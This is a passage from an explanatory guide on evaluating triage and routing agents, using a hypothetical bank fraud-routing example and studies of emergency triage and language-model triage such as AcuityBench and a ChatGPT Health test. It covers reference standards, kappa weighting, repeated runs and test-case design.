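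Care can also change the outcome the evaluator plans to use. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* applied the Californian rule to patients with three dangerous conditions. When the researchers checked a sample of records by hand, they agreed with more than 95% of the "undertriaged" and "correct" labels but with fewer than half of the "overtriaged" ones. Ambulance crews had already diagnosed some of these overtriaged patients with a major heart attack, and nurses had rightly given them level 1. The patients passed through the emergency department so quickly that nobody there performed an intervention the rule could count. The researchers left the overtriaged group out of their analysis.

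A bank could easily make the same mistake. An agent marks a message urgent, an investigator freezes the account, and no money leaves. If the bank defines fraud by money lost, its records now show a false alarm, and the agent looks worse the better the fraud team does its job. (Other outcomes never reach the records at all, which is a separate problem.)

Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that a patient's triage level itself affects how many resources doctors use and whether they admit the patient. To that extent, a high level helps produce the tests and admissions that are later used to confirm it.

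No standard method has emerged for deciding the correct route. Sibilio (2026) describes RemEDy, a project that will combine expert and clinician consensus with real-time assessments, but its final results aren't due until 2029.

### How Sax and colleagues labeled 5.3 million visits

The Californian study shows how to turn ordinary records into a reference standard. It covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments between 2016 and 2020.

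Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses began by listing treatments that indicate how ill a patient is. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts work toward agreement by giving their views over several rounds and revising them after seeing the group's answers. They sorted the treatments into four levels, and a patient's most critical event determined their intervention level. Level 1 covers lifesaving events within an hour of arrival, such as putting a patient on a ventilator, emergency admission to intensive care, or death in the department. Level 2 includes the same events after the first hour, along with certain critical drugs.

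The team then wrote a rule for each ESI level that a nurse might assign, combining these interventions with the number of different resources the patient used:

| Nurse's level | Undertriage if the patient later had | Overtriage if the patient later had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than 2 resources and no level 1 or 2 intervention |
| 2 | a level 1 intervention | fewer than 2 resources |
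| 3 | a level 1 or 2 intervention | fewer than 2 resources |
| 4 | 2 or more resources, admission, or any listed intervention | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, admission, or any listed intervention | (not possible) |

To test the rules, the team compared the computer's labels with more than 400 patient records and adjusted the definitions until reviewers agreed with over 90% of the labels. Pairs of reviewers then read 200 random records without seeing the computer's labels, and this time agreement was 96%. The remaining disagreements came mostly from things the records capture poorly, such as pain, long consultations and social difficulties.

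That is more checking than most outcome standards get, but the reviewers were the same eight people who had written the rules. Their 96% agreement shows that the computer applies the rules as they intended, not that other clinicians would accept them. Also, only 3.3% of visits involved undertriage, so a random sample of 200 would contain about seven such visits, too few to tell us much about the undertriage label, which matters most.

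A single item in a definition can also change the totals a lot. Among level 3 patients, the critical drug that most often led to an undertriage label was concentrated dextrose, which doctors give for dangerously low blood sugar. It accounts for about 12,000 visits, or a fifth of what the team called "meaningful" undertriage. Some of these patients may have had low blood sugar when the nurse saw them, while others may have worsened in the waiting room. The rules count both groups as undertriaged, which is right only if the nurse could have known on arrival everything a patient would later need.

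### Choosing the denominator

The Californian totals of 3.3% and 28.9% are shares of all visits. Sax and colleagues also report that the ESI had a sensitivity of 65.9% for high-acuity patients, those who later had a level 1 or 2 intervention. Nurses gave the other 34.1% of these patients a level of 3, 4 or 5.

Nurses undertriaged one visit in thirty, but they rated one in three high-acuity patients too low. If the roughly 58,000 high-acuity patients they missed were 34.1% of all such patients, there were about 170,000 in total, so missing every one of them would have affected only 3.2% of visits.

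As with Agent A's missed frauds, the rate depends on the denominator, and here it also depends on which error the evaluator counts:

| Error | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any undertriage | All visits | 3.3% |
| High-acuity patient rated 3 to 5 | All visits | about 1.1% |
| High-acuity patient rated 3 to 5 | All patients rated 3 to 5 | about 1.3% |
| High-acuity patient rated 3 to 5 | High-acuity patients | 34.1% |
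| Patient with a level 1 intervention rated 2 to 5 | Patients with a level 1 intervention | 60.9% |
| Patient with a level 1 intervention rated 3 to 5 | Patients with a level 1 intervention | 14.1% |

*Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, a public summary from Kaiser Permanente, the health system where the study took place, reports that the method underestimated severity 3% of the time. Anyone who read only that figure would reasonably conclude that undertriage is a minor problem.

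The highest rate, 60.9%, can also mislead. Most of those errors were patients whom nurses had placed at level 2 instead of level 1. The Brazilian hospital sends patients at both levels straight to a room, so Hinson and colleagues merged the two levels before counting errors. An evaluator should likewise count the errors that change what happens to a case, divide missed urgent cases by all cases that needed the urgent route, and report the number of cases beside the percentage.

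These Californian figures all describe version 4 of the ESI. The Emergency Nurses Association announced the handbook for version 5 in March 2023, in *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations*. The new version has clearer wording at the decision points and material on bias. Sax and colleagues warn that their results don't carry over to it. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2024) also used version 4 in a follow-up on children, and called for research on version 5. Nobody seems to have published an accuracy study of the new version yet. An agent's error rates also go out of date when its model changes, but the evaluator can reuse the labeled cases.

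### When experts disagree

An expert standard works only as far as the experts agree. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured that agreement while building *AcuityBench*, a test of whether language models can tell how urgently someone needs care. Its 914 cases come from five public collections and include forum posts, written medical cases and conversations with chatbots. Each case has one of four answers, from least to most urgent: A (staying at home and watching the symptoms), B (an appointment in the coming weeks), C (an appointment in the next day or two) or D (going straight to an emergency department).

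The team could translate existing labels directly for 247 cases. Twenty emergency physicians labeled the other 667, and five of them read each case independently. A physician could choose one level, or two neighboring levels if both were defensible. The median of the five ratings became the case's label.

The team then separated agreed cases from ambiguous ones. For every pair of physicians, they took the gap between the two levels and squared it, counting a two-level answer as a match with either of its levels. If the average over all pairs was above 0.75, the case was ambiguous. For example:

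- With votes of B, B, C, C, C, six of the ten pairs differ by one level. The average is 6/10 = 0.6, so the case counts as agreed.
- With votes of A, C, C, C, C, four pairs differ by two levels, and each of these counts as 4. The average is 16/10 = 1.6, so the case is ambiguous.

By this rule, 450 cases were agreed and 217 were ambiguous. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.863 for the agreed cases and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones. These figures differ partly because the team put the cases with the most disagreement into one group before measuring agreement within each group. Alpha for all 667 cases together was 0.545, which is the better guide to how well emergency physicians agree on cases like these.

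In 70 of the 217 ambiguous cases, the votes ranged from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Real messages were especially hard, and 133 of the 362 forum posts were ambiguous.

The simplest response is to drop such cases, as Linzmayer and colleagues do when they measure accuracy. The best model chose the right level in 85.3% of the 527 clear cases when asked for a level directly (conversational answers gave different results). This is a fair way to compare models where a right answer exists, but it gives a poor estimate of how an agent will perform at work, because the agent will also have to handle the hard third of cases.

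Evaluators can also accept a range of levels. Linzmayer and colleagues do this for 170 cases whose final label covers two neighboring levels, and the models gave an acceptable answer in 74% to 91% of them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was acceptable, it was the more urgent level 75% of the time, compared with 37% for GPT-5-mini. Accepting a range hides this difference, so evaluators who do so should also report which level each model chooses more often. A range also stops being useful if it is too wide, because no agent can fail a case where both A and D are acceptable.

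The evaluator can also score an agent against the whole spread of opinion. Linzmayer and colleagues ran each model five times on each ambiguous case and compared its answers with the physicians' votes. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of levels by which the model's answers would have to move to match the votes. If one physician says B, two say C and two say D, and the model says D every time, the distance is

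0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.8 levels.

The models scored between 0.82 and 0.96, and their answers generally showed much more certainty than the physicians' did. Even when the team pooled the answers of three leading models, more than half of the answers fell on a single level in 91% of the ambiguous cases. The physicians' answers were about that concentrated in only 8% of those cases.

This comparison helps find overconfidence, but it would be a bad target for routing. An agent could match the physicians' spread of answers by choosing at random in the right proportions, and then two customers with identical messages would get different treatment. It is better for the agent to give a consistent, defensible answer and flag doubtful cases.

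It helps to know why the experts disagree. Linzmayer and colleagues asked another emergency physician to review 20 of the most disputed cases and compared the answers with those of GPT-5.4, which had seen the panel's votes. The physician and the model chose the same level in only 10 cases, but the physician rated the model's explanation of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20. In one case involving a bat, both thought the decision depended on whether the bat could have touched the patient's skin. The physician would have kept the patient at home, while the model would have sent them to the emergency department.

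The evidence is limited to one reviewer and 20 cases, but it suggests that people often agree about what is uncertain and disagree about how much risk justifies urgent care. That disagreement is about how harmful it is to miss an urgent case relative to escalating a non-urgent one. Unless the evaluator gives the panel a ratio between these harms, each expert will apply their own, and the labels will mix judgments about the case with judgments about how bad each mistake would be.

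A model used to settle the disputes may be misled by the votes it is given. In 40 cases on which the physicians had agreed completely, the team gave GPT-5.4 fake votes that suggested a dispute. The model still chose the correct level in 18 of 20 non-urgent cases, but in only 14 of 20 emergencies.

### Setting a standard at the bank

A bank should use both its later records and investigators' readings of the messages to give each test message two separate labels. One label records whether fraud was in progress, and the other records whether the message deserved the urgent route given what was known when it arrived.

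1. Define the event so that good work can't erase it. "Fraud in progress" could mean that a criminal made or attempted a payment, or talked the customer into one, within a day of the message. Attempts that the bank blocked count as fraud. Investigators, complaints staff and someone who works with victims should each draft a definition before they agree on one.
2. Check the definition against full case files, using people who didn't write it. A random 200 messages would contain about two frauds, so take 100 that the definition labels as fraud and 100 that it doesn't.
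3. Rebuild each message as it stood on arrival, with the account data available then. Remove the agent's decision, later notes and the outcome.
4. Have five investigators who didn't handle the case read each message separately. Tell them that the bank treats a missed fraud as 50 times as bad as a needless check, and that only about one message in a hundred reports fraud, because the test set will contain more. Ask for a route and a rough probability of fraud.
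5. Decide how to combine their answers, and fix the labels, before anyone runs the agent.

A majority vote is a poor way to combine investigators' estimates when the threshold is low. Suppose two investigators put the chance of fraud in a message at 10% and three put it at 1%. At a threshold of 2%, the vote is three to two against the urgent route. But the average estimate is 4.6%, which is above the threshold, so the message should go to the urgent queue unless the bank has some reason to trust the three lower estimates more. The evaluator should keep such messages in the test and report them as a separate group.

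Now suppose the panel reads the 100 frauds, mixed in with ordinary messages, and the evaluator compares its verdicts with Agent A's decisions (the numbers are invented):

| Panel's verdict on the message | Frauds | Marked urgent by Agent A | Missed by Agent A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 85 | 76 | 9 |
| Split | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Not urgent | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Agent A's sensitivity is 80% for all frauds and 89% for frauds that the panel would have marked urgent. The bank needs both figures. In nine of the missed frauds, the agent failed to act on something that experienced people could see in the message. In six, the message gave the panel no reason to worry, perhaps because the customer only asked for a new card, and the bank could catch these only by giving the agent more account data or having it ask a question. The victims lose their money either way, so a vendor shouldn't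 be able to report the 89% alone.

The panel's judgment is a better measure of overtriage than the outcome, because at a threshold of 2% many messages that belong in the urgent queue will turn out to be harmless. The panel should therefore also read a sample of Agent A's 520 false alarms. If it would have marked 60 out of 100 as urgent, then about 312 of the 520 were reasonable precautions and about 208 were mistakes. All 520 take up staff time and belong in the cost comparison, but the 208 are the ones to reduce, because the agent could stop raising them without taking risks that the panel would reject.

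## Measure agreement between raters and between repeated runs

With labels in place, the evaluator can set the agent's routes beside them and measure how well they match. The same measurement works for two investigators who read the same message, or for one agent that reads it twice. Triage researchers usually rely on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck. (Krippendorff's alpha, which Linzmayer and colleagues used for their five physicians, makes a similar correction for larger panels.)

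### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who each mark very few messages urgent will agree on most messages even if both choose at random. Kappa removes that part of the agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes kappa as the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

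Agent A routes 94.6% of the bank's messages correctly. It marks 6% urgent, while 1% really are, so

p_e = 0.06 × 0.01 + 0.94 × 0.99 = 0.9312

κ = (0.946 − 0.9312) / (1 − 0.9312) ≈ 0.22.

Agent B's kappa is 0.10. The "agent" that marks nothing urgent has a kappa of 0, since its 99% accuracy is exactly what chance would give. Kappa is therefore an improvement on accuracy, which ranked that agent first.

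But kappa ignores the direction of the errors. Swap the rows and columns of Agent A's table, so that 600 messages report fraud and the agent marks only 100 urgent:

| Swapped agent | Fraud in progress | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Marked not urgent | 520 | 9,380 | 9,900 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The agent now misses 520 frauds instead of raising 520 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 13% instead of 80%, and at a cost ratio of 50 its errors cost 26,020 units instead of 1,520. Kappa is still 0.22, because the formula treats the two raters alike. That makes sense for two investigators when neither is the standard for the other, but much less sense when one "rater" is the reference standard.

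A sensible policy can also produce a low kappa. If Agent A still marked 600 messages urgent but caught all 100 frauds, its kappa would be only 0.27, the highest value possible with those totals, because 500 of the 600 would still be false alarms. Researchers often describe kappa using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who based its bands on personal opinion. The scale calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", so this agent would rate only "fair" despite catching every fraud.

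Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If one message in ten reported fraud, Agent A's kappa would be 0.67, even with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. Van der Wulp (2010), in *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, therefore recommends plotting kappa beside the lowest and highest values the data allow, and using the same correction for chance when comparing two triage systems. Otherwise, an agent tested on a balanced set of cases will look better than the same agent tested on real traffic.

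*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* uses Gwet's AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. AC1's estimate of chance agreement, unlike kappa's, is very small when events are rare. At the bank, AC1 is 0.83 for Agent B, 0.94 for Agent A and 0.99 for the agent that marks nothing urgent. This is the same ranking as accuracy, so AC1 is a poor choice when urgent cases are rare.

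### Credit for near misses

On a five-level scale, plain kappa counts a level 1 patient rated 2 as just as wrong as a level 1 patient rated 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The formula stays the same, but p_o and p_e become average credits instead of shares of exact agreement. With k levels and a gap of d levels between the two ratings, the usual choices, which MedCalc's *Inter-rater agreement* sets out, are

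linear credit = 1 − d / (k − 1)

quadratic credit = 1 − d² / (k − 1)².

For five levels, this gives:

| Gap between the ratings | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 level | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 levels | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 levels | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 levels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only two routes, as at the bank, all three versions give the same answer.

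Bergs, Verelst and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital*, show how much the choice matters. They trained nurses in the ESI, gave them written cases, and compared their levels with the answers in the ESI manual. The nurses were right 77.5% of the time. From the same ratings, the researchers calculated four values of kappa:

| Weights | Kappa |
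|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Linear | 0.84 |
| Quadratic | 0.92 |
| Triage-weighted | 0.79 |

All four look respectable, but the nurses got 37.8% of the ratings wrong for level 2 cases, which the manual calls high-risk, and 99.2% of those errors were undertriage. Bergs and colleagues conclude that the "good" overall figure masked clinically important errors.

*A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* compares two ways for ambulance crews to sort patients into red, yellow and green. It argues for quadratic weights because moving a red patient to yellow is less serious than moving one to green. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that weighted kappa penalizes one-level disagreements too lightly. Since very sick patients are rare and most cases fall in the middle of the scale, large disagreements seldom occur, and the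 result looks better than it should.

Mirhaghi's position is the stronger one for five-level scales. Large errors should lower the agreement score more than small ones, but that principle doesn't determine how much credit a small error deserves. Quadratic weights give a one-level error 75% credit on a three-color scale and 94% on a five-level scale, although the harm to the patient may be the same. They also give a one-level error the same credit anywhere on the scale, so rating a level 2 patient as 3 counts the same as rating a level 4 patient as 5. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS as an assessment of the quality*, which covers ratings of how hospital staff treat inpatients, rejects both standard weighting schemes for this reason and tries several of its own.

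### Weights that reflect the harm

In *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, van der Wulp and van Stel (2009) proposed triage-weighted kappa, which weights each triage error by how serious it is. Van der Wulp had found that the existing weights gave too much credit for wrong levels, and the new ones substantially lowered the measured reliability of triage systems. Twomey, Wallis and colleagues (2010) called it "a more appropriate triage reliability measure" in the subtitle of their letter to the journal, *Triage-weighted kappa*, and the journal printed a reply from van der Wulp and van Stel.

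Custom weights can also make agreement look better. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* (Cairós-Ventura, Novo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2019) compared nurses' levels for 240 patients with a standard that two doctors set at discharge. Its published weights give a credit of 0.85 for a disagreement between levels 2 and 3, 0.95 between levels 3 and 4, and 0.99 between levels 4 and 5. Disagreements between levels 1 and 2 get no credit, and neither do gaps of more than one level.

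In the study by Cairós-Ventura and colleagues, nurses gave 55% of patients the same urgency level as the doctors and were one level off for the rest. The study reports a kappa of 0.88, using custom weights. Recalculated from the published table, kappa is 0.30 unweighted, 0.47 with linear weights and 0.67 with quadratic weights. The custom weights produce the higher figure because nearly all the errors were among levels 3, 4 and 5, where those weights barely penalize a one-level error. That may be a fair clinical judgment, but a reader who saw only "0.88, very good" would be unlikely to guess that the nurses and doctors disagreed on 45% of patients.

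These Spanish weights are also symmetric. They treat a nurse who rates a level 2 patient as 3 just like a nurse who rates a level 3 patient as 2. An evaluator who has a reference standard can instead charge more for undertriage, using the cost ratio. Weighted kappa then becomes

κ = 1 − (cost of the agent's errors) / (cost expected by chance).

At a ratio of 50, Agent A's errors cost 1,520 units. An agent that marked 600 messages at random would on average miss 94 frauds and raise 594 false alarms, at a cost of 594 + 50 × 94 = 5,294 units. So Agent A's cost-weighted kappa is 1 − 1,520/5,294 = 0.71, and the swapped agent's is 0.13. Unlike ordinary kappa, this version distinguishes an agent that raises false alarms from one that misses frauds.

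The bank still shouldn't use cost-weighted kappa to decide which agent to buy. At a cost ratio of 55, Agent A's errors cost 1,620 units and Agent B's cost 1,680, but B has the higher kappa, 0.73 against 0.72. B marks more messages urgent, and marking that many at random would cost more, so B's actual errors look better by comparison. The bank pays for the errors themselves, so it should choose by total cost or net benefit and use kappa only to measure consistency.

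### A language model and two triage nurses

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested two versions of a triage system on the notes of 236 patients at a Hong Kong hospital. Both used the language model DeepSeek-V3. The baseline was given the patient's notes and the definitions of the five urgency levels. The full version also retrieved relevant sections of the local triage guidelines and similar patients from 3,000 past visits. Two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience independently set the correct level from the same notes, and a third settled their disagreements.

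Besides the five levels, Wong and Wong compared three broader groups that match how the hospital works. Immediate patients (levels 1 and 2) go straight in, urgent patients (level 3) wait about 32 minutes, and non-urgent patients (levels 4 and 5) wait about 240 minutes. The last two rows below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for each group.

| | Baseline | With retrieval |
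|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy, five levels | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Quadratic kappa, five levels | 0.801 | 0.902 |
| Quadratic kappa, three groups | 0.759 | 0.882 |
| Patients in too urgent a group | 68 | 30 |
| Patients in too low a group | 4 | 3 |
| Immediate patients rated urgent | 0 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Urgent patients rated non-urgent | 4 of 82 | 0 of 82 |

The baseline got almost half the levels wrong and still had a quadratic kappa of 0.80. Retrieval clearly helped, mostly by reducing overtriage, and it also changed which patients waited too long. The baseline sent four urgent patients to the four-hour queue but undertriaged no immediate patients. The full version kept urgent patients out of that queue but left three immediate patients waiting about half an hour. Which is worse depends on what was wrong with those seven patients, and neither kappa nor the undertriage totals (four and three)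 reflect that.

The two nurses agreed with each other at a quadratic kappa of 0.887, and the full system agreed with the consensus at 0.902. Wong and Wong conclude that the system is about as consistent as experts. The comparison slightly favors the system, because a consensus removes some of each nurse's individual errors and is usually easier to match than a single person. A fairer test would compare the system with each nurse separately, or compare a third nurse with the consensus.

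Wong and Wong also checked the levels against what later happened to 226 of the patients. Of these, 130 turned out to be seriously ill or to need substantial treatment or admission. The full system put 124 of them in the top three levels, the baseline 122, and the nurses on duty 117. Of the other 96 patients, whose cases turned out to be milder, the full system put 77 in the bottom two levels, the baseline 66, and the nurses 78.

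Wong and Wong built a harm index that combines the two kinds of error. It assigns 5 points for each patient in the most severe group sent to the non-urgent queue (which never happened), 2 for each moderately severe patient sent there, and 1 for each mild case that was overtriaged. The full system scored 13.7 points per 100 patients, the nurses 19.5 and the baseline 20.3.

For the errors that did occur, this treats undertriaging a patient as twice as bad as overtriaging one, which is a very low ratio. The baseline undertriaged five fewer patients than the nurses did and overtriaged 12 more, so it ranks last at this ratio but would beat the nurses at any ratio above 2.4. The full system beats the nurses at any ratio above about one seventh, so its lead over them doesn't depend on the chosen weights.

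### Nurses who rated the same cases twice

Test-retest reliability is how well a rater agrees with their own earlier ratings. Rutschmann, Hugli and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability of the revised Swiss Emergency Triage Scale*, had 58 nurses rate 30 simulated cases and repeat them three months later. The simulator gave only the complaint at first, and the nurses had to ask for anything else, including vital signs. The mean kappa between each nurse's two sets of ratings was 0.86. Agreement between different nurses was lower, at 0.68.

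The nurses seem to have had settled habits that differed from person to person. The average number of vital signs a nurse requested per case ranged from fewer than one to more than five, and each additional vital sign raised the odds of a correct rating by 29%. For the most urgent cases, 13.1% of the nurses' ratings were less urgent than the expert panel's. A nurse who rarely asks for a pulse can be consistent and still keep missing the same kind of patient.

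*Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) in Saudi Arabia* (Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi, 2015) reports a similar gap among ten nurses. Kappa was 0.871 for the nurses' agreement with themselves, but 0.632 unweighted and 0.770 weighted for agreement between senior and junior nurses. Mirhaghi's letter criticizes the 0.871 as if it measured agreement between nurses. Evaluators can prevent this confusion by always stating which two sets of ratings a kappa compares.

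### Run the agent again

*Intrarater Reliability* (Gwet, 2008) defines test-retest agreement as a rater's consistency with itself. It defines a rater as "any data-generating system", so the measure also applies to software. An agent is easier to retest than a nurse, because the evaluator can clear the agent's memory and run it again immediately instead of waiting months for the nurse to forget the cases.

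A language model can give different answers to the same message because it usually picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Wong and Wong set it to zero, which should remove the randomness, and ran each system five times. The full system's accuracy still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, or about two patients.

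The evaluator has to compare repeated runs message by message, because the totals can match even when individual customers get different answers. Suppose Agent A catches 80 of the 100 frauds on Monday's run and 80 again on Tuesday's. They could be the same 80, or the two runs could share only 60, in which case 40 customers would have been treated differently on the two days.

More runs also make occasional errors easier to catch. If the agent misroutes a message one time in ten, five runs have a 41% chance of showing the error and 20 runs have an 88% chance. It makes sense to do the extra runs on urgent cases, where a single wrong route can cause serious harm, and to use the settings the agent will have in live use.

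Repeated runs don't replace a larger set of cases. Wong and Wong give a 95% confidence interval of 0.901 to 0.904 for the full system's five-level kappa, but this covers only the variation between runs on the same 236 patients. For the three-group kappa, they resampled the patients instead, and the interval was 0.840 to 0.920. The wider interval is a much better guide to how the system might do on future patients.

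Then the evaluator can change things that shouldn't affect the route:

- **Wording.** Have staff rewrite each message with the same facts. "Someone is taking money out of my account" might become "there are payments going out now that I didn't make". Two investigators should confirm that both versions deserve the same route, because a small change of wording can change the facts. Count changes toward the less urgent route separately.
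- **Order.** If the agent sees several messages at once or remembers earlier ones, shuffle them. A suspicious payment may look minor after five emptied accounts. Storm-Versloot, Ubbink and colleagues (2009) did this with people, giving 18 nurses the same 50 cases in a different order after four to six weeks. If the agent handles each message separately with no memory, order can't matter and the test is unnecessary.
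- **Version.** Keep a fixed set of labeled messages and run it before every update. An update can be a new model, new instructions or, for a system like Wong and Wong's, new past cases in the store it searches.

(Changing the format in which the agent has to answer can alter its routes too, but that belongs with the design of test cases.)

Evaluators should compare versions case by case too. Suppose the old version catches 80 frauds and the new one catches 82. The new version might have caught 10 that the old one missed and missed 8 that the old one caught. McNemar's test, which Wong and Wong used to compare their systems, uses only the cases where the two versions differ. A split of 10 to 8 could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that the new version is better. Someone should still read the eight new misses, because they might all involve the same scam. The evaluator should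 also run the old version twice, since some of the 18 changes would probably have occurred without any update.

### Why more copies don't settle it

A repeatable agent can still be wrong. An agent that marks nothing urgent gives the same answer every time and misses every fraud. Lowering the temperature makes answers on borderline messages more repeatable, but a fraud that the agent used to catch half the time may now get the wrong route every time.

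Suppose the bank runs Agent A 20 times on each of the 100 frauds and finds this:

| Result over 20 runs | Frauds |
|---|---|
| Urgent every time | 75 |
| Urgent about half the time | 10 |
| Not urgent every time | 15 |

On average, a single run catches 80 frauds. Two runs give the same route for about 95 of the 100, but 15 of those 95 are frauds the agent never catches.

A majority vote among five copies of Agent A would catch 80% of frauds on average, the same as one copy. Every copy catches the 75 easy frauds, the majority would catch about half of the other 10, and no number of copies would find the 15 hard ones. By contrast, if five investigators each caught 80% of frauds and their errors were unrelated, the majority would catch 94%. Marking a message urgent if any of the five copies does so would raise Agent A's total to about 85, but it would also cause more false alarms.

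For the same reason, a second copy of the model can't serve as the reference standard. If the bank used one to label its test messages, those 15 frauds would be labeled "not urgent". The agent's misses would then count as correct answers, and kappa would be high because the bank had compared the model with itself.

A different model may share some of the errors, since companies train their models on much of the same text. The bank can measure this overlap by counting the frauds that both models miss. If each model misses 20 of the 100 frauds and their errors are unrelated, they should miss about 4 of the same frauds. If they miss 15 of the same frauds, the second model adds little as a check. Some overlap is unavoidable because a few messages give no hint of fraud, so it helps to compare the count with the number of frauds that two investigators both miss.

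### What to report

The most useful result is the full table of counts, with the agent's routes down one side and the reference standard across the top. Readers can use it to calculate kappa with other weights, as the Spanish table allowed, or to apply a different cost ratio. The equivalent for repeated runs is a table showing how often the agent sent each urgent case down the urgent route.

An evaluator who reports a kappa should name the weights used, or list them if they are not standard. The evaluator should also say which two sets of ratings the kappa compares, and whether its confidence interval accounts for variation across new cases or only across new runs of the same cases.

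A report should list undertriage separately and give the number of urgent cases used to calculate it. Cairós-Ventura and colleagues report that nurses' sensitivity for urgent patients was 89%, with a confidence interval of 85% to 93%. Their table shows that only nine of the 240 patients were urgent by the doctors' standard, and the nurses caught eight. The published interval is about what one would get by counting all 240 patients as urgent. With only nine urgent patients, the interval should extend from about 52% to nearly 100%, so the study can't show whether the nurses miss almost no urgent patients or close to half of them.

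## Build test cases that expose dangerous misses

Nine urgent patients were too few to show how well the Spanish nurses caught emergencies. Evaluators of routing agents choose their test cases, so they can include enough urgent ones. They also have to decide whether to write the cases or take them from records, how many rare or slowly developing emergencies to include, whether the agent gets one message or a conversation, and whether it answers with a label or in its own words. A widely reported test of ChatGPT Health shows how much these choices affect the measured rate of undertriage.

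### The ChatGPT Health test

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers the public's health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it from January 9 to 11, when it ran on the model GPT-5-mini according to their log. They started with 30 medical scenarios and wrote two vignettes for each, one with only the symptoms and history, and one that added vital signs, examination findings and test results. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by combining four changes:

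- the patient's race (Black, or unstated, which stood for white)
- the patient's gender
- whether family or friends had played down the symptoms
- whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance or transport

That made 960 prompts, each requiring a one-letter answer on the scale that AcuityBench later adopted. The scale runs from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and C means see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Three doctors had set the correct letters using clinical guidelines, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighboring letters.

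The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' own institution, this became "more than half of cases that physicians determined required emergency care". The counts behind the percentage are as follows:

| Scenario | Undertriaged, with test results | Undertriaged, symptoms only | Total |
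|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| **Both** | 18 of 32 | 15 of 32 | **33 of 64** |
| Four textbook emergencies, tested later | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

(Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.) Only these two of the 30 scenarios had D as the sole correct answer. In 12 others, including appendicitis and a bleeding stomach, the doctors accepted either C or D, so telling those patients to see a doctor within two days counted as correct.

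A journal reviewer objected that the study included very few emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing ChatGPT Health on a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta on January 27, and it sent all of these patients to the emergency department. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds of testing. Pooling all six emergency scenarios lowers the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use, because the rate depends on how many hard scenarios the researchers picked.

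The asthma result is still informative. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and tests showed raised carbon dioxide, which suggests that breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health noted this as an early warning sign, but then reassured the patient, who could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger is that an illness will get worse. That is plausible, but it rests mostly on one asthma patient. Ketoacidosis also develops over time, and ChatGPT Health got 27 of those 32 responses right. A proper test of the idea would need dozens of cases in which an emergency is still developing.

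### Sixteen variants of one patient are not 16 patients

We learn almost nothing about how the system would handle a different emergency by changing the asthma patient from a man to a woman. The same reviewer applied this point to the whole study, arguing that if the variations hardly affect the answers, the researchers haven't really tested the model 960 times.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated cases that would carry the same amount of information:

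effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number of responses per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the responses to one scenario are. If they are no more alike than responses to different scenarios, ρ is 0 and the 64 responses count as 64 cases. If they are identical, ρ is 1 and the 64 responses count as two. The counts in the table give a ρ of about 0.67, so the effective sample size is

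64 / (1 + 31 × 0.67) ≈ 3.

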